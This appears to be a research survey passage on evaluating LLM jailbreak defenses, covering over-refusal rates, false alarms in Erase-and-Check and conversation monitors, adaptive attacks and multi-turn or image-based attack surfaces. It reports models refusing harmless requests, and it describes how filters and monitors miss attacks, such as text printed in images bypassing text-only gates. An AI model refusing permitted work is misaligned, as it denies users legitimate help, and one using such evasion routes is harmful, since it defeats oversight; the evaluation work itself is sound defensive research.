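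Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.70 percent. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.12 percent of harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80 percent. In one case, Llama declined to help build a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. Refusal rates also vary by subject, which an overall average would hide. On another test set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

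Models that refused more were not reliably safer. Airavata, the model with the 40.70 percent rate, still produced unsafe content for 11.70 percent of toxic prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 0.16 percent. Across all 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate essentially does not predict its vulnerability. That is somewhat too strong for 21 models, since the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. The result also compares different models, so it does not apply to adjusting a single gate. Lowering a gate's threshold will still catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

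Newer commercial models answer nearly every prompt in the older over-refusal sets. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent each of 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six production models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated". Ranking models therefore requires harder sets, but saturated sets are useful for auditing a defense. If a model answers nearly all the prompts on its own, almost any refusal that appears once the defense is running comes from the defense. The gates in the table above show that sets that are easy for a model can still be hard for a filter.

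Jordan's tests point to two further problems with running each prompt once and in isolation. First, a refusal can be due to chance. Jordan took four fresh samples of every refused prompt outside the harmful group, and each model had between 9 and 144 prompts that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. If a model refuses such a prompt with the defense and answers it without, the defense may not be the cause. Second, refusals can depend on earlier messages. In a separate test, nine models received 60 requests for a critical opinion about real institutions, either as the first message or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. All nine complied less often after the factual question, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The size of the effect may not carry over to other requests, since all 60 follow one template. But over-refusal sets test prompts one at a time, so their rates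 may understate how often people meet refusals in the middle of a conversation.

Some successors focus on a single field. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and argues that refusal rate alone misranks frontier models on such prompts. It also includes a separate control set of 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time, each run five times per model. Without such a control, a model that answers everything would look perfect. Fifteen prompts are enough to identify such a model, but too few to distinguish between models that differ only slightly.

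All these sets depend on someone's judgment of which requests are harmless, and people disagree. Jordan kept 1,149 of the pooled prompts in a separate "controversial" group. Auditors who count refusals as errors should probably leave such prompts out or report them separately.

### The soundness claim for Erase-and-Check

Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check on a corpus of jailbreak prompts that contained no harmless requests, so the false positive rate is undefined. They nonetheless report that the defense's soundness "holds up" because 93.84 percent of conversations produced no false positives.

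It's unclear what the 93.84 percent measures. The published counts rule out the most obvious reading, that it is the share of conversations in which the filter never flagged a failed attack. The filter flagged 283 records, and the attack had failed in 192 of them. Each conversation has three records, so at least 64 of the 600 conversations contained such a flag, and at most 89.3 percent had none.

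Alongside this figure, the paper reports a "detection accuracy" of 87.18 percent, which is just as hard to interpret. In a corpus that contains only attacks, accuracy should be the share of attacks detected, but the filter labeled only 15.72 percent of the records unsafe.

The defense's certificate doesn't cover soundness, though Pratap and colleagues also describe soundness as one direction of the certificate. Kumar and colleagues say that they certify nothing about safe prompts, and they argue that nobody would deliberately make a harmless prompt look harmful. But *0%, 45%, or 99%* points out that an attacker who can't get harmful answers from a guarded system may still be able to sabotage it by making it refuse ordinary requests.

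Even taken at face value, 93.84 percent would be a poor result. It would mean a false alarm in about one conversation in sixteen.

### How false alarms accumulate

Erase-and-Check is exposed to false alarms by design, because it blocks a prompt if any one of its checks raises a flag. Suppose each check wrongly flags a harmless text with probability p, and the checks err independently. The probability that n checks produce at least one false alarm is

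1 − (1 − p)^n

When the defense erases up to 20 tokens, it makes 21 checks, one on the full prompt and 20 on shortened versions. At p = 1 percent, it would block 19 percent of harmless prompts.

| Number of checks | Harmless prompts blocked if p = 0.1% | Harmless prompts blocked if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 21 | 2.1% | 19.0% |
| 199 | 18.1% | 86.5% |

The last row corresponds to the deepest setting in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, who erased 198 tokens on average. The published procedure would need 199 checks per prompt at that depth. Raising the limit extends the guarantee to longer attack strings but also causes more false alarms.

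Assuming that the filter's errors are independent is pessimistic. A prompt without its last three words is nearly the same text as the prompt without its last four, so the filter will tend to get both right or both wrong. If all its errors fell on the same prompts, 21 checks would block no more harmless prompts than one. But cutting words can also turn a harmless prompt into one the filter should flag. For example, "Who is the murderer in Hamlet?" is harmless for the publisher's chatbot, but it becomes "Who is the murderer" without its last two words.

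The false-positive rates in the original measurements are far below 19 percent. With up to 20 erased tokens, the version that uses Llama 2 as its filter correctly labeled 97 percent of 520 safe prompts. The version that uses DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, correctly labeled 98 percent of 120 safe prompts. For 21 independent checks to block only 3 percent of safe prompts, each would have to err about 0.15 percent of the time.

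The variant for up to six scattered tokens gives better evidence that the checks are not independent. It has to check 60,460 versions of a 20-token prompt. If each check had an independent 0.01 percent chance of error, the defense would block more than 99 percent of harmless prompts of that length. In the test, the small classifier wrongly flagged one of 120 harmless prompts, or 0.8 percent.

Training probably explains much of this. Kumar and colleagues trained the classifier partly on shortened versions of safe prompts, so it learned to recognise fragments as safe. Llama 2 had no such training. Its accuracy fell faster when the defense removed blocks of text from the middle of prompts than when it erased text from the end, and removing blocks also requires many more checks. Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because Llama 2's accuracy and running time both got worse beyond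 that.

Both results concern easy prompts. Kumar and colleagues generated their safe prompts with ChatGPT, for both training and testing, and did not choose them to look dangerous. An operator can't assume 97 or 98 percent for borderline requests, and the 2026 audit doesn't report a rate for them. An auditor could easily measure the rates for borderline requests and real traffic by running the defense once on XSTest and once on a sample of that traffic.

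The same arithmetic applies to layered defenses. Five gates in a row that each block a different 1 percent of harmless requests will together block about 5 percent.

### The monitor's confusion table

Pratap and colleagues did count false alarms for the conversation monitor. The table sorts the 6,000 attack conversations by whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether the jailbreak succeeded.

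| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak succeeded | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| Jailbreak did not succeed | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor flagged 12.1 percent of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1 percent of the other conversations. Of the 829 conversations it flagged, 306 were successful jailbreaks, a precision of 36.9 percent.

The monitor's precision was 37 percent, but 42.1 percent of all the conversations were successful jailbreaks, so picking conversations at random would have been right more often. Dividing 12.1 by 15.1 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a successful jailbreak by 0.80, which makes it slight evidence in this data that the jailbreak did not succeed.

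Differences between the six pooled models don't explain this pattern. They could have, because the monitor raised the most alarms on Gemma, which attackers rarely jailbroke, and fewer than half as many on DeepSeek, which they jailbroke most. But based on the published totals for each model, the monitor would have flagged about 362 successful jailbreaks if alarms and jailbreaks were unrelated within every model, and it flagged 306.

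A plausible explanation is that the monitor and the models respond to the same warning signs. An attacker who words a turn too openly may trigger both an alarm and a refusal, while a subtler attacker avoids both. The figures also pool results from two monitors, a keyword scorer for half the conversations and a language model for the other half. Pratap and colleagues say the most important follow-up to this part of their study is to report results for each monitor separately.

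### Base rates

More than four in ten conversations in the audit ended in a jailbreak. The share would be far smaller on a public service, and the monitor's precision would fall with it. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and the monitor flags jailbreaks and other conversations at the same rates as in the audit. In a million conversations, it would flag 121 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and about 150,400 of the other 999,000 conversations. Its precision would be 0.08 percent, or one real jailbreak in roughly 1,240 alarms.

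Even a much better monitor would have low precision at the same base rate. Sequential Monitors reports a defense success rate of 93 percent on its own benchmark. A monitor that caught 93 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of other conversations would have a precision of only 8.5 percent, or about eleven false alarms for every real one. For half of its alarms to be right, its false positive rate would have to be below 0.1 percent. A strict limit on false alarms therefore matters a great deal for any defense that monitors all of a service's traffic.

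### Whether a flagged failure is a false positive

Pratap and colleagues call the 3,474 conversations without a successful jailbreak "clean", but all of them were failed attempts by a person to get harmful content. Whether the 523 alarms on these conversations are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for.

If the monitor's job is to detect jailbreak attempts, all 829 of its alarms were correct, but this 100 percent precision was guaranteed because the test contained only attempts. The monitor flagged 13.8 percent of them. Its false positive rate is unknown, as is Erase-and-Check's.

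If the monitor's job is to predict harm, the 523 alarms do count as false. But whether an alarm is false then depends on the model behind the monitor, since the same alarm on the same conversation would be a false positive if the model refuses and a true positive if it complies. If the operator lets the monitor halt conversations, as its designers intended, a jailbreak stopped in time would also count as a false alarm because it didn't succeed.

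Counting attempts seems better for soundness, which is meant to protect people with harmless requests, not failed attackers. On that view, the base-rate calculation above is an illustration rather than a forecast, because its 15.1 percent comes from failed attacks and real harmless conversations would presumably trigger fewer alarms. Pratap and colleagues say they tuned the monitor's threshold on separate data to a fixed limit on false alarms. The alarm rate on harmless conversations at that threshold would be more useful to an operator than the 15.1 percent.

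### The defense that refuses everything

A gate that blocks nothing has a false positive rate of zero. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested two text-only gates on prompts whose text was inside an image, where the gates could not read it. Neither gate blocked any of the 200 harmless prompts or the 100 harmful ones.

The opposite extreme is a defense that reduces attack success to zero by refusing every request. The same study found a configuration that comes close. It used SAGE, a defense that wraps each request in instructions to check it for harm before answering, and attached an unrelated image to the prompt. On three older Gemini models, attack success fell to between 0 and 8 percent, the best safety figures in the comparison, but the models refused 74 to 100 percent of harmless prompts.

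SAGE did not cause all of those refusals. The researchers also measured how often each model refused the same 100 harmless prompts without the defense, and without the image.

| Model | No defense, no image | SAGE, no image | No defense, image | SAGE, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 71% | 79% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 47% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 91% | 78% | 100% |
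| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 59% | 20% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 14% | 63% | 23% |

With an image attached, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 79 percent of harmless prompts even without SAGE, so SAGE added only 14 points, compared with 53 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception in the table, as SAGE cut its refusals of harmless prompts with an image from 63 to 23 percent. Without an image, SAGE raised refusals on every model, and on Flash-Lite they rose from 11 to 91 percent.

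## Completeness: which attacks still get through?

The Gemini models that refused nearly every prompt also stopped nearly every attack. A defense that lets harmless requests through has to tell them apart from attacks, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

Completeness is how fully a defense stops the attacks in a stated class. The strictest claim is that no attack in the class gets through. One successful attack refutes this claim, and failed attacks prove it only if they cover the whole class. For example, an auditor can check whether a filter stops 50 particular role-play prompts by running all 50, but testing can't prove that it stops every role-play attack, because people can always write new ones.

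An attack from outside the class doesn't refute the claim, just as a case that doesn't meet a theorem's conditions doesn't refute the theorem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) makes the same point about image classifiers, which an attacker can cause to mislabel a picture by altering it slightly.

Most defenses let some attacks through, so auditors usually test a claim weaker than completeness, about the share of attacks from some source that the defense stops. That share can be for the detector or for the whole pipeline.

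### Missed attacks and successful attacks

A detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags. For a gate that blocks everything it flags, recall and attack success are related as follows:

ASR = (1 − recall) × share of missed attacks that the model answers

An attack that the gate misses but the model refuses lowers the gate's recall without raising the attack success rate (ASR). A gate with zero recall in front of a model that answers 10 percent of attacks gives an ASR of 10 percent. So does a gate with 80 percent recall in front of a model that answers half of the attacks that reach it. Swapping the models without changing their answer rates would raise the ASR to 50 percent with the first gate and lower it to 2 percent with the second.

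In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, the perplexity detector had a recall of zero, yet only 346 of its 3,000 records (11.5 percent) were successful jailbreaks. A reader who saw only the second figure might think the detector stopped nearly nine attacks in ten.

ASR can't measure a gate's recall on a model that already refuses every attack. Four of the six models in the audit refused all 100 single-turn prompts without any defense. On those models, ASR would be zero whether the gate caught every attack or never fired. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, partly because attacks on these older models often succeed, which makes differences between defenses easier to see. It checks newer models separately.

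Recall also depends on which attacks are included. The conversation monitor's 12.1 percent recall covers only successful jailbreaks. If every alarm had halted its conversation in time, successful jailbreaks would have dropped from 2,526 to 2,220, and the ASR from 42.1 to 37.0 percent. The monitor's other 523 alarms were for attacks that failed anyway, so they could not have lowered the ASR.

### The "miss rate" of Erase-and-Check

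Pratap and colleagues report a "miss rate" of 32.16 percent for Erase-and-Check. This is 91 divided by 283, the share of successful jailbreaks among the records whose shortened versions all counted as unsafe. A real miss rate would divide by all the jailbreaks or all the attacks, so the figure doesn't show that the defense catches about two jailbreaks in three, as an operator would probably assume.

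*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that defense reports include a joint table of outcomes as well as the attack success rate (ASR). The published figures for Erase-and-Check are enough to build one.

| | Jailbreak succeeded | Jailbreak did not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortened versions unsafe | 91 | 192 | 283 |
| All shortened versions safe | 146 | 1,371 | 1,517 |
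| Total | 237 | 1,563 | 1,800 |

The 32.16 percent leaves out the 146 jailbreaks in the second row. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the filter missed those 146 out of 237 jailbreaks, a miss rate of 61.6 percent. It detected the other 91, but the pipeline answered them anyway. Blocking them would have reduced the ASR from 13.2 to 8.1 percent, so the audit would have understated what the defense can do.

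The "unsafe" label may not be the filter's verdict. A consistent filter that reads only the prompt would give each prompt the same verdict for all six models, so the number of unsafe records would be a multiple of six. There are 283, which is not a multiple of six, so either the label depended on the model or the filter was inconsistent. If the label describes something other than the filter's verdict, the published counts don't give the filter's recall.

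The published confidence interval for the figure, 27.0 to 37.8 percent, is also too narrow. It assumes the 283 records are independent, but each conversation contributes up to three of them. Counting each group of three as one observation would widen the interval to roughly 24 to 42 percent.

### Zero successes in 100 attempts

Suppose 100 attacks all fail. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5 percent or more is

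p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a defense blocks all 100 attacks in a test, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 2.95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. When all n attacks are blocked, 3/n is a good approximation of this limit. The two-sided Wilson interval that Pratap and colleagues use gives a higher limit of 3.7 percent. At a rate of 3 percent, someone who tried 25 different attacks from the same source would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

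The bound assumes independent trials, but collections of jailbreaks often contain variants of the same template. If 100 prompts consisted of 20 templates with five variants each, and all variants of a template succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 13.9 percent. The corpus that Pratap and colleagues used draws on at least one family of templates, so the 3 percent bound is probably too low for the four models that refused everything.

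The bound also applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models without added defenses. Six of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while another succeeded 94 percent of the time. Repeating any of those six would not have revealed the model's vulnerability to the other attack.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. An attacker who deliberately searches for that failure may still find it.

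### The argument for adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that every evaluation of a defense needs adaptive attacks.

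1. A robust defense withstands every attack that the threat model allows. Carlini and colleagues call this a "negative goal", because it requires showing that no attack works.
2. The attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers make the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, and keep only the keys secret. A defense may hold a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The fresh random changes in SmoothLLM qualify.
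3. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defenses. Such an attack may fail against a new defense simply because it fits badly, and a small adjustment might make it work.
4. Someone who wants the harmful output will make that adjustment.

If all four hold, the failure of existing attacks is weak evidence that a defense works, and testers have to try to break it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that specific defense. Carlini and colleagues call a defense's success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested thirteen published defenses with adaptive attacks. For each one, the researchers read the original paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, then built an attack around them.

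In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models. They assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much work it takes. They argue that a defense isn't secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They add that a defense designed around known attacks is likely to overfit to them, because public attack sets are small and people can always invent new attacks. They also want tests to include human attackers, because people still find attacks on language models that automated search misses, whereas automated search was the stronger method against image classifiers.

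Nasr and colleagues used such methods to beat 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

An operator could reasonably question the assumptions about attackers' knowledge and computing power. Many people who try a jailbreak on a public service presumably paste in a prompt they found online, and for them the success rate of public prompts is more relevant. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But once one skilled attacker publishes a working prompt, everyone else can copy it. A claim of completeness also covers skilled attackers unless its threat model excludes them.

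Adaptive testing doesn't prove completeness. Nasr and colleagues note that an empirical evaluation that finds no successful attack has only failed to prove that the defense is broken. A report of such a result should therefore include the search budget and the attack methods.

### The case for fixed attack sets

Adaptive attacks can take a lot of computation or human effort. Standard GCG makes 256,000 queries to optimize one 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, which few auditors could repeat for every defense.

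*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses with fixed attacks on 420 cases but, because of the cost, ran adaptive attacks on only 40. Some defenses with low attack success rates under the fixed attacks had rates of up to 50 percent under the adaptive ones. With 40 cases, a measured rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 65 percent. The researchers also chose the 40 cases from those they classed as vulnerable, which may explain part of the difference.

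Other researchers can rerun a fixed set of attacks. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework with 342 harmful samples, 19 attack methods and 29 defenses, so anyone can test a new defense under the same conditions as earlier ones. Adaptive attacks, like red teaming in general, are harder to repeat. They also make it harder to compare the model with and without the defense, because prompts tuned against the defended model may not be the best ones against the undefended model.

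Published success rates for attacks don't reproduce exactly. Fang and colleagues had AI agents reimplement 30 attacks from the original papers and, where available, their code. The new success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones because increases and decreases mostly canceled out. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

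The best argument for fixed sets of attacks is that a failure against public attacks is already decisive, which is the argument Pratap and colleagues gave for their own audit. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense, but they mention that two researchers once did so to show that some defenses failed even against such attackers.

Blocking a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence for a defense as those attacks age. Luo and Han tested three well-known persona prompts, which tell the model to play a fixed character. With up to five attempts per request, none of the prompts got more than 1 of 100 harmful requests past GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Without any disguise, the same requests succeeded 7 times on GPT-4o and 5 times on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han suspect that developers have trained newer models against these personas. If so, almost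 any defense on those two models would look excellent when tested with these prompts.

According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a fixed set of attacks held back from a defense's designers tests whether the defense generalizes across a declared distribution, while a new adaptive attack tests whether the defense has changed what an attacker can exploit. It makes sense to run the fixed set first and spend money on adaptive attacks only for defenses that pass it.

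### Mean, worst attack and union

Many papers that test a defense against several attacks report the mean result. The figures from Fang and colleagues show how much a mean can obscure about individual attacks.

| Model (no added defense) | Mean ASR over 30 attacks | Lowest | Highest | Attacks at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 |
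| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

GPT-OSS-120B's mean attack success rate is about a third of GPT-5.1's, but the difference is much smaller for an attacker who knows which attack works best on each model. The mean also depends on which attacks the testers include. Adding ten attacks that never work on GPT-5.1 would lower its mean from 29.5 to 22.1 percent without making the model any safer.

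Reporting a mean for each type of attack helps only partly. GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 26.0 percent against attacks that obfuscate the request, but that group includes the attack with 94 percent success and another with 90 percent.

The main alternatives are the success rate of the worst attack and the union, which is the share of requests that at least one attack gets through. Write I(d, a) = 1 if attack a succeeds on request d, and 0 if it fails. With D requests and A attacks,

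mean = Σ I(d, a) ÷ (D × A), summed over all requests and attacks

worst attack = the largest value, over all attacks a, of Σ I(d, a) ÷ D, summed over requests

union = (number of requests d for which some attack has I(d, a) = 1) ÷ D

Suppose the detective publisher has ten secrets and an auditor tries three attacks. The first reveals secrets 1 to 4, the second reveals 5 to 7, and the third reveals 7 and 8. The attacks reveal a mean of 30 percent of the secrets, the strongest reveals 40 percent, and the union of all three is 80 percent. If the two weaker attacks revealed the same number of secrets as before, but only ones the strongest also reveals, the mean and the strongest attack's share would stay the same, while the union would fall to 40 percent.

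Readers therefore can't calculate the union from a table of success rates. On Claude Sonnet 4, Luo and Han measured rates of 60, 24, 0 and 0 percent for four attacks that disguise the request. The mean is 21 percent and the maximum is 60 percent, but the union could be anywhere from 60 to 84 percent. Readers can calculate it if the auditor publishes the outcome of each attack on each request.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the union, which counts success per input over all attacks. It avoids inconclusive comparisons in which each defense does better against a different attack. It is also the closest of the three measures to the strict completeness claim, since a request counts as protected only if every attack on it fails. The success rate of the worst attack is more relevant for an attacker who learns a single method and uses it for everything. The mean predicts the success rate in real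 traffic only if attackers use the attacks in the same proportions as the test, which is unlikely.

The union can only rise as testers add attacks, and repeated attempts at the same request also raise it, so two unions are comparable only if testers put similar effort into each. Luo and Han address this by giving every attack in a group the same maximum number of queries per request, so an attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times.

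The union also accumulates the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 2 percent of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, a model that resists all 30 attacks on every request would still have a union of about 45 percent. Keeping that false result below 5 percent would require a judge that misjudges at most about one in 600 failed attacks.

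## Attack surfaces: does protection carry over from one to another?

A completeness claim covers a stated class of attacks, and nearly all the classes discussed so far consist of single text messages. People also interact with models through long conversations and uploaded images. An operator who has tested a defense on one of these kinds of input needs to know how much of the protection carries over to the others.

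### What the attacker sends and what the defense sees

To audit a defense, it helps to split an attack surface into two parts: what the attacker may send, and how much of it the defense receives.

Suppose the detective publisher's chatbot accepts typed messages and photos, and a filter checks each typed message separately. If a reader types a question about the murderer in one message, the filter checks the whole question. If the reader spreads it over ten messages about alibis, the filter checks ten fragments that seem unrelated. It doesn't check a photo of a handwritten question at all. A filter that checked the whole conversation would do better with the ten messages, even though the reader sent the same text.

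### Four kinds of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In the table, the effect of a defense is the attack success rate without it minus the rate with it.

| What might carry over | What an auditor has to measure |
|---|---|
| A defense's effect, to another surface | Success rates with and without the defense, on both surfaces |
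| A ranking of models, to another surface | Success rates of many models on both surfaces, all with the same defense or all with none |
| A defense, to another model | Success rates with and without the defense, on both models |
| A result, to another attack collection | The same measure for the same defense, model and surface, on both collections |

Comparing a defense's effect across attack surfaces requires the undefended success rate on each surface, which is easy to leave out. Suppose a filter cuts attack success on single messages from 40 to 10 percent, and 30 percent of attacks in conversations succeed with the filter running. If 60 percent of the conversation attacks succeed without the filter, it lowers success by 30 percentage points on both surfaces, even though a higher share of attacks still succeeds in conversations. If 30 percent succeed without it, the filter has no effect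 in conversations.

### From single messages to conversations

Pratap and colleagues tested six models on single messages without a defense, and on four-turn conversations with the conversation monitor running.

| Model | Single message, no defense | Four turns, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 75.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% |
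| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 5.0% |

They conclude that a model's own safety training does not transfer across attack types and that single-turn results "did not predict multi-turn outcomes for any of our six models".

Neither conclusion is about a defense, and the data can't support a conclusion about one. Nobody ran the five single-turn defenses on conversations or the monitor on single messages, and there were no undefended conversations. The results table lists a change of +28.8 points for the monitor against the single-message baseline, but that number combines the change of surface with the addition of the monitor. According to the table's caption, the monitor's rates are not comparable with the others. The four-turn rates may be close to what they would be without the monitor, since 306 conversations count as successful jailbreaks even though the monitor flagged them.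 If an alarm didn't end the conversation, the monitor had little chance to lower the rate.

Pratap and colleagues are right about the level of risk. DeepSeek refused all 100 single messages but still had the highest attack success rate in conversations, so a perfect single-message score doesn't show that a model will resist attacks in conversations.

The evidence on ranking is much weaker. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Of the nine pairs of models with different single-message rates, seven keep their order in conversations. Both exceptions involve DeepSeek, and without it the correlation is 0.89. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.44 would still occur one time in five. Even the best possible match would be weak evidence, because with four models tied at zero it would occur by chance one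 time in 30. Six models are too few to show whether single-message results predict the ranking in conversations.

So much depends on DeepSeek that errors by the audit's judge, Llama Guard 3, could matter. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, compared a version of Llama Guard with human evaluators. The Llama Guard version wrongly marked 60 percent of the harmless answers from a smaller DeepSeek model as harmful, but only 2 percent of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Such a judge has few answers to misread when a model refuses everything, but many when a conversation is full of innocent-looking questions. Part of the 75.7 percent could therefore be judge error, though probably not most of it.

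### More turns or more attempts

A conversation gives the attacker several responses instead of one, a chance to adjust each message to the last response, and a target model that has its own earlier responses in context. Only the third requires a conversation. PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request, also provides the first two, but it sends each version to the target without the earlier exchanges.

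Four independent single-message attempts would succeed at least once 67 percent of the time on Phi-4 and 96 percent on Granite, more often than the four-turn conversations did. For the models with no successes in 100, the true single-message rate could be as high as 2.95 percent, so four attempts would succeed at most 11 percent of the time. The conversations succeeded more often than that on DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma. If the 100 prompts amounted to only 20 independent templates, the limit would be 45 percent and only DeepSeek would exceed it. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain DeepSeek's result. But the conversations also used different prompts, so the turns may not explain it either.

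Many published comparisons do not give each attack the same number of attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated attack, reports 86 percent success over five turns, compared with 35 percent for single messages, and attributes the difference to the adaptive exchange. But if five independent attempts each had a 35 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time.

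Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others. Song and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeded within one, five and ten attempts. In the five tests where a single attempt succeeded 34 to 41 percent of the time, an attack succeeded within five attempts 50 to 78 percent of the time. Repetition could therefore account for much of the gain *AutoAdv* reports, but perhaps not all of it.

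Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much the attacker's budget matters. They ran five multi-turn attacks with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and again with a common limit of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, one attack's success rate fell from 81.1 to 45.9 percent and another's stayed at about 24 percent, so the gap between them shrank from 57 points to 21. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. All five attacks use conversations, so the experiment can't show whether a conversation adds anything beyond extra attempts.

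*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes closer to answering this. It gives each multi-turn attack one conversation of at most five turns, and adjusts the single-message attacks so that they query the target about as often. PAIR, for example, gets five tries, each in a new conversation. But the attacks still differ in quality as well as in their use of conversation. A cleaner test would run the same attack twice with the same number of queries, and remove the earlier turns from the target's context in one of the runs.

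Song and colleagues also compared single messages with conversations, and found that conversations succeeded more often, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. In categories of harm where single messages seldom worked, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. Selection probably inflates this figure. The benchmark keeps only conversations that had already succeeded against most of a group of test models, and the paper describes no such selection for single messages. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-message rates also makes a large gain more likely, since some of those rates will be low by chance.

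A smaller test in the same paper mostly avoids this problem. In that test, the attack generator turned 50 new harmful requests into conversations, with one trial each.

| Model | Original message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains here are between 3 and 13 points, and on Llama the longer conversations worked less well than the shorter ones. The comparison is still biased toward conversations, because a generator trained to produce attacks wrote them, while the single messages were left unchanged. The samples are also small, so an observed rate of 8 percent in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 19 percent. An older study, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), found that some models were more vulnerable to single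 messages and others to conversations, but it ran each prompt only once.

The size of the gap is therefore much less certain than the large published differences suggest. Conversations are still a separate surface for a defense, even if models are equally vulnerable to attacks in single messages and in conversations, because a filter that checks one message at a time bases each decision on only part of what the attacker sends.

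Song and colleagues compared two defenses designed for conversations with an undefended baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, X-Boundary cut attack success from 62.1 to 18.1 percent, and NBF-LLM cut it to 24.0 percent. On GPT-4.1-mini, NBF-LLM cut it from 71.0 to 19.4 percent. Measuring whether these large effects carry over from conversations to single messages would require the same comparison on single messages.

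### The same request as text and as an image

*0%, 45%, or 99%* contains a much better controlled comparison of surfaces. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests as ordinary text to Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that reads both text and images, then sent the same words as plain text printed in an image. Every image came with the same text prompt, which asked the model to answer the question shown. The requests were not disguised, so if a gate missed them, clever wording could not have been the reason.

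| Gate | Blocked as text | Blocked as image | Attack success, text | Attack success, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3% | 6% |
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 | 0 | 2% | 4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 99 | 99 | 0% | 0% |

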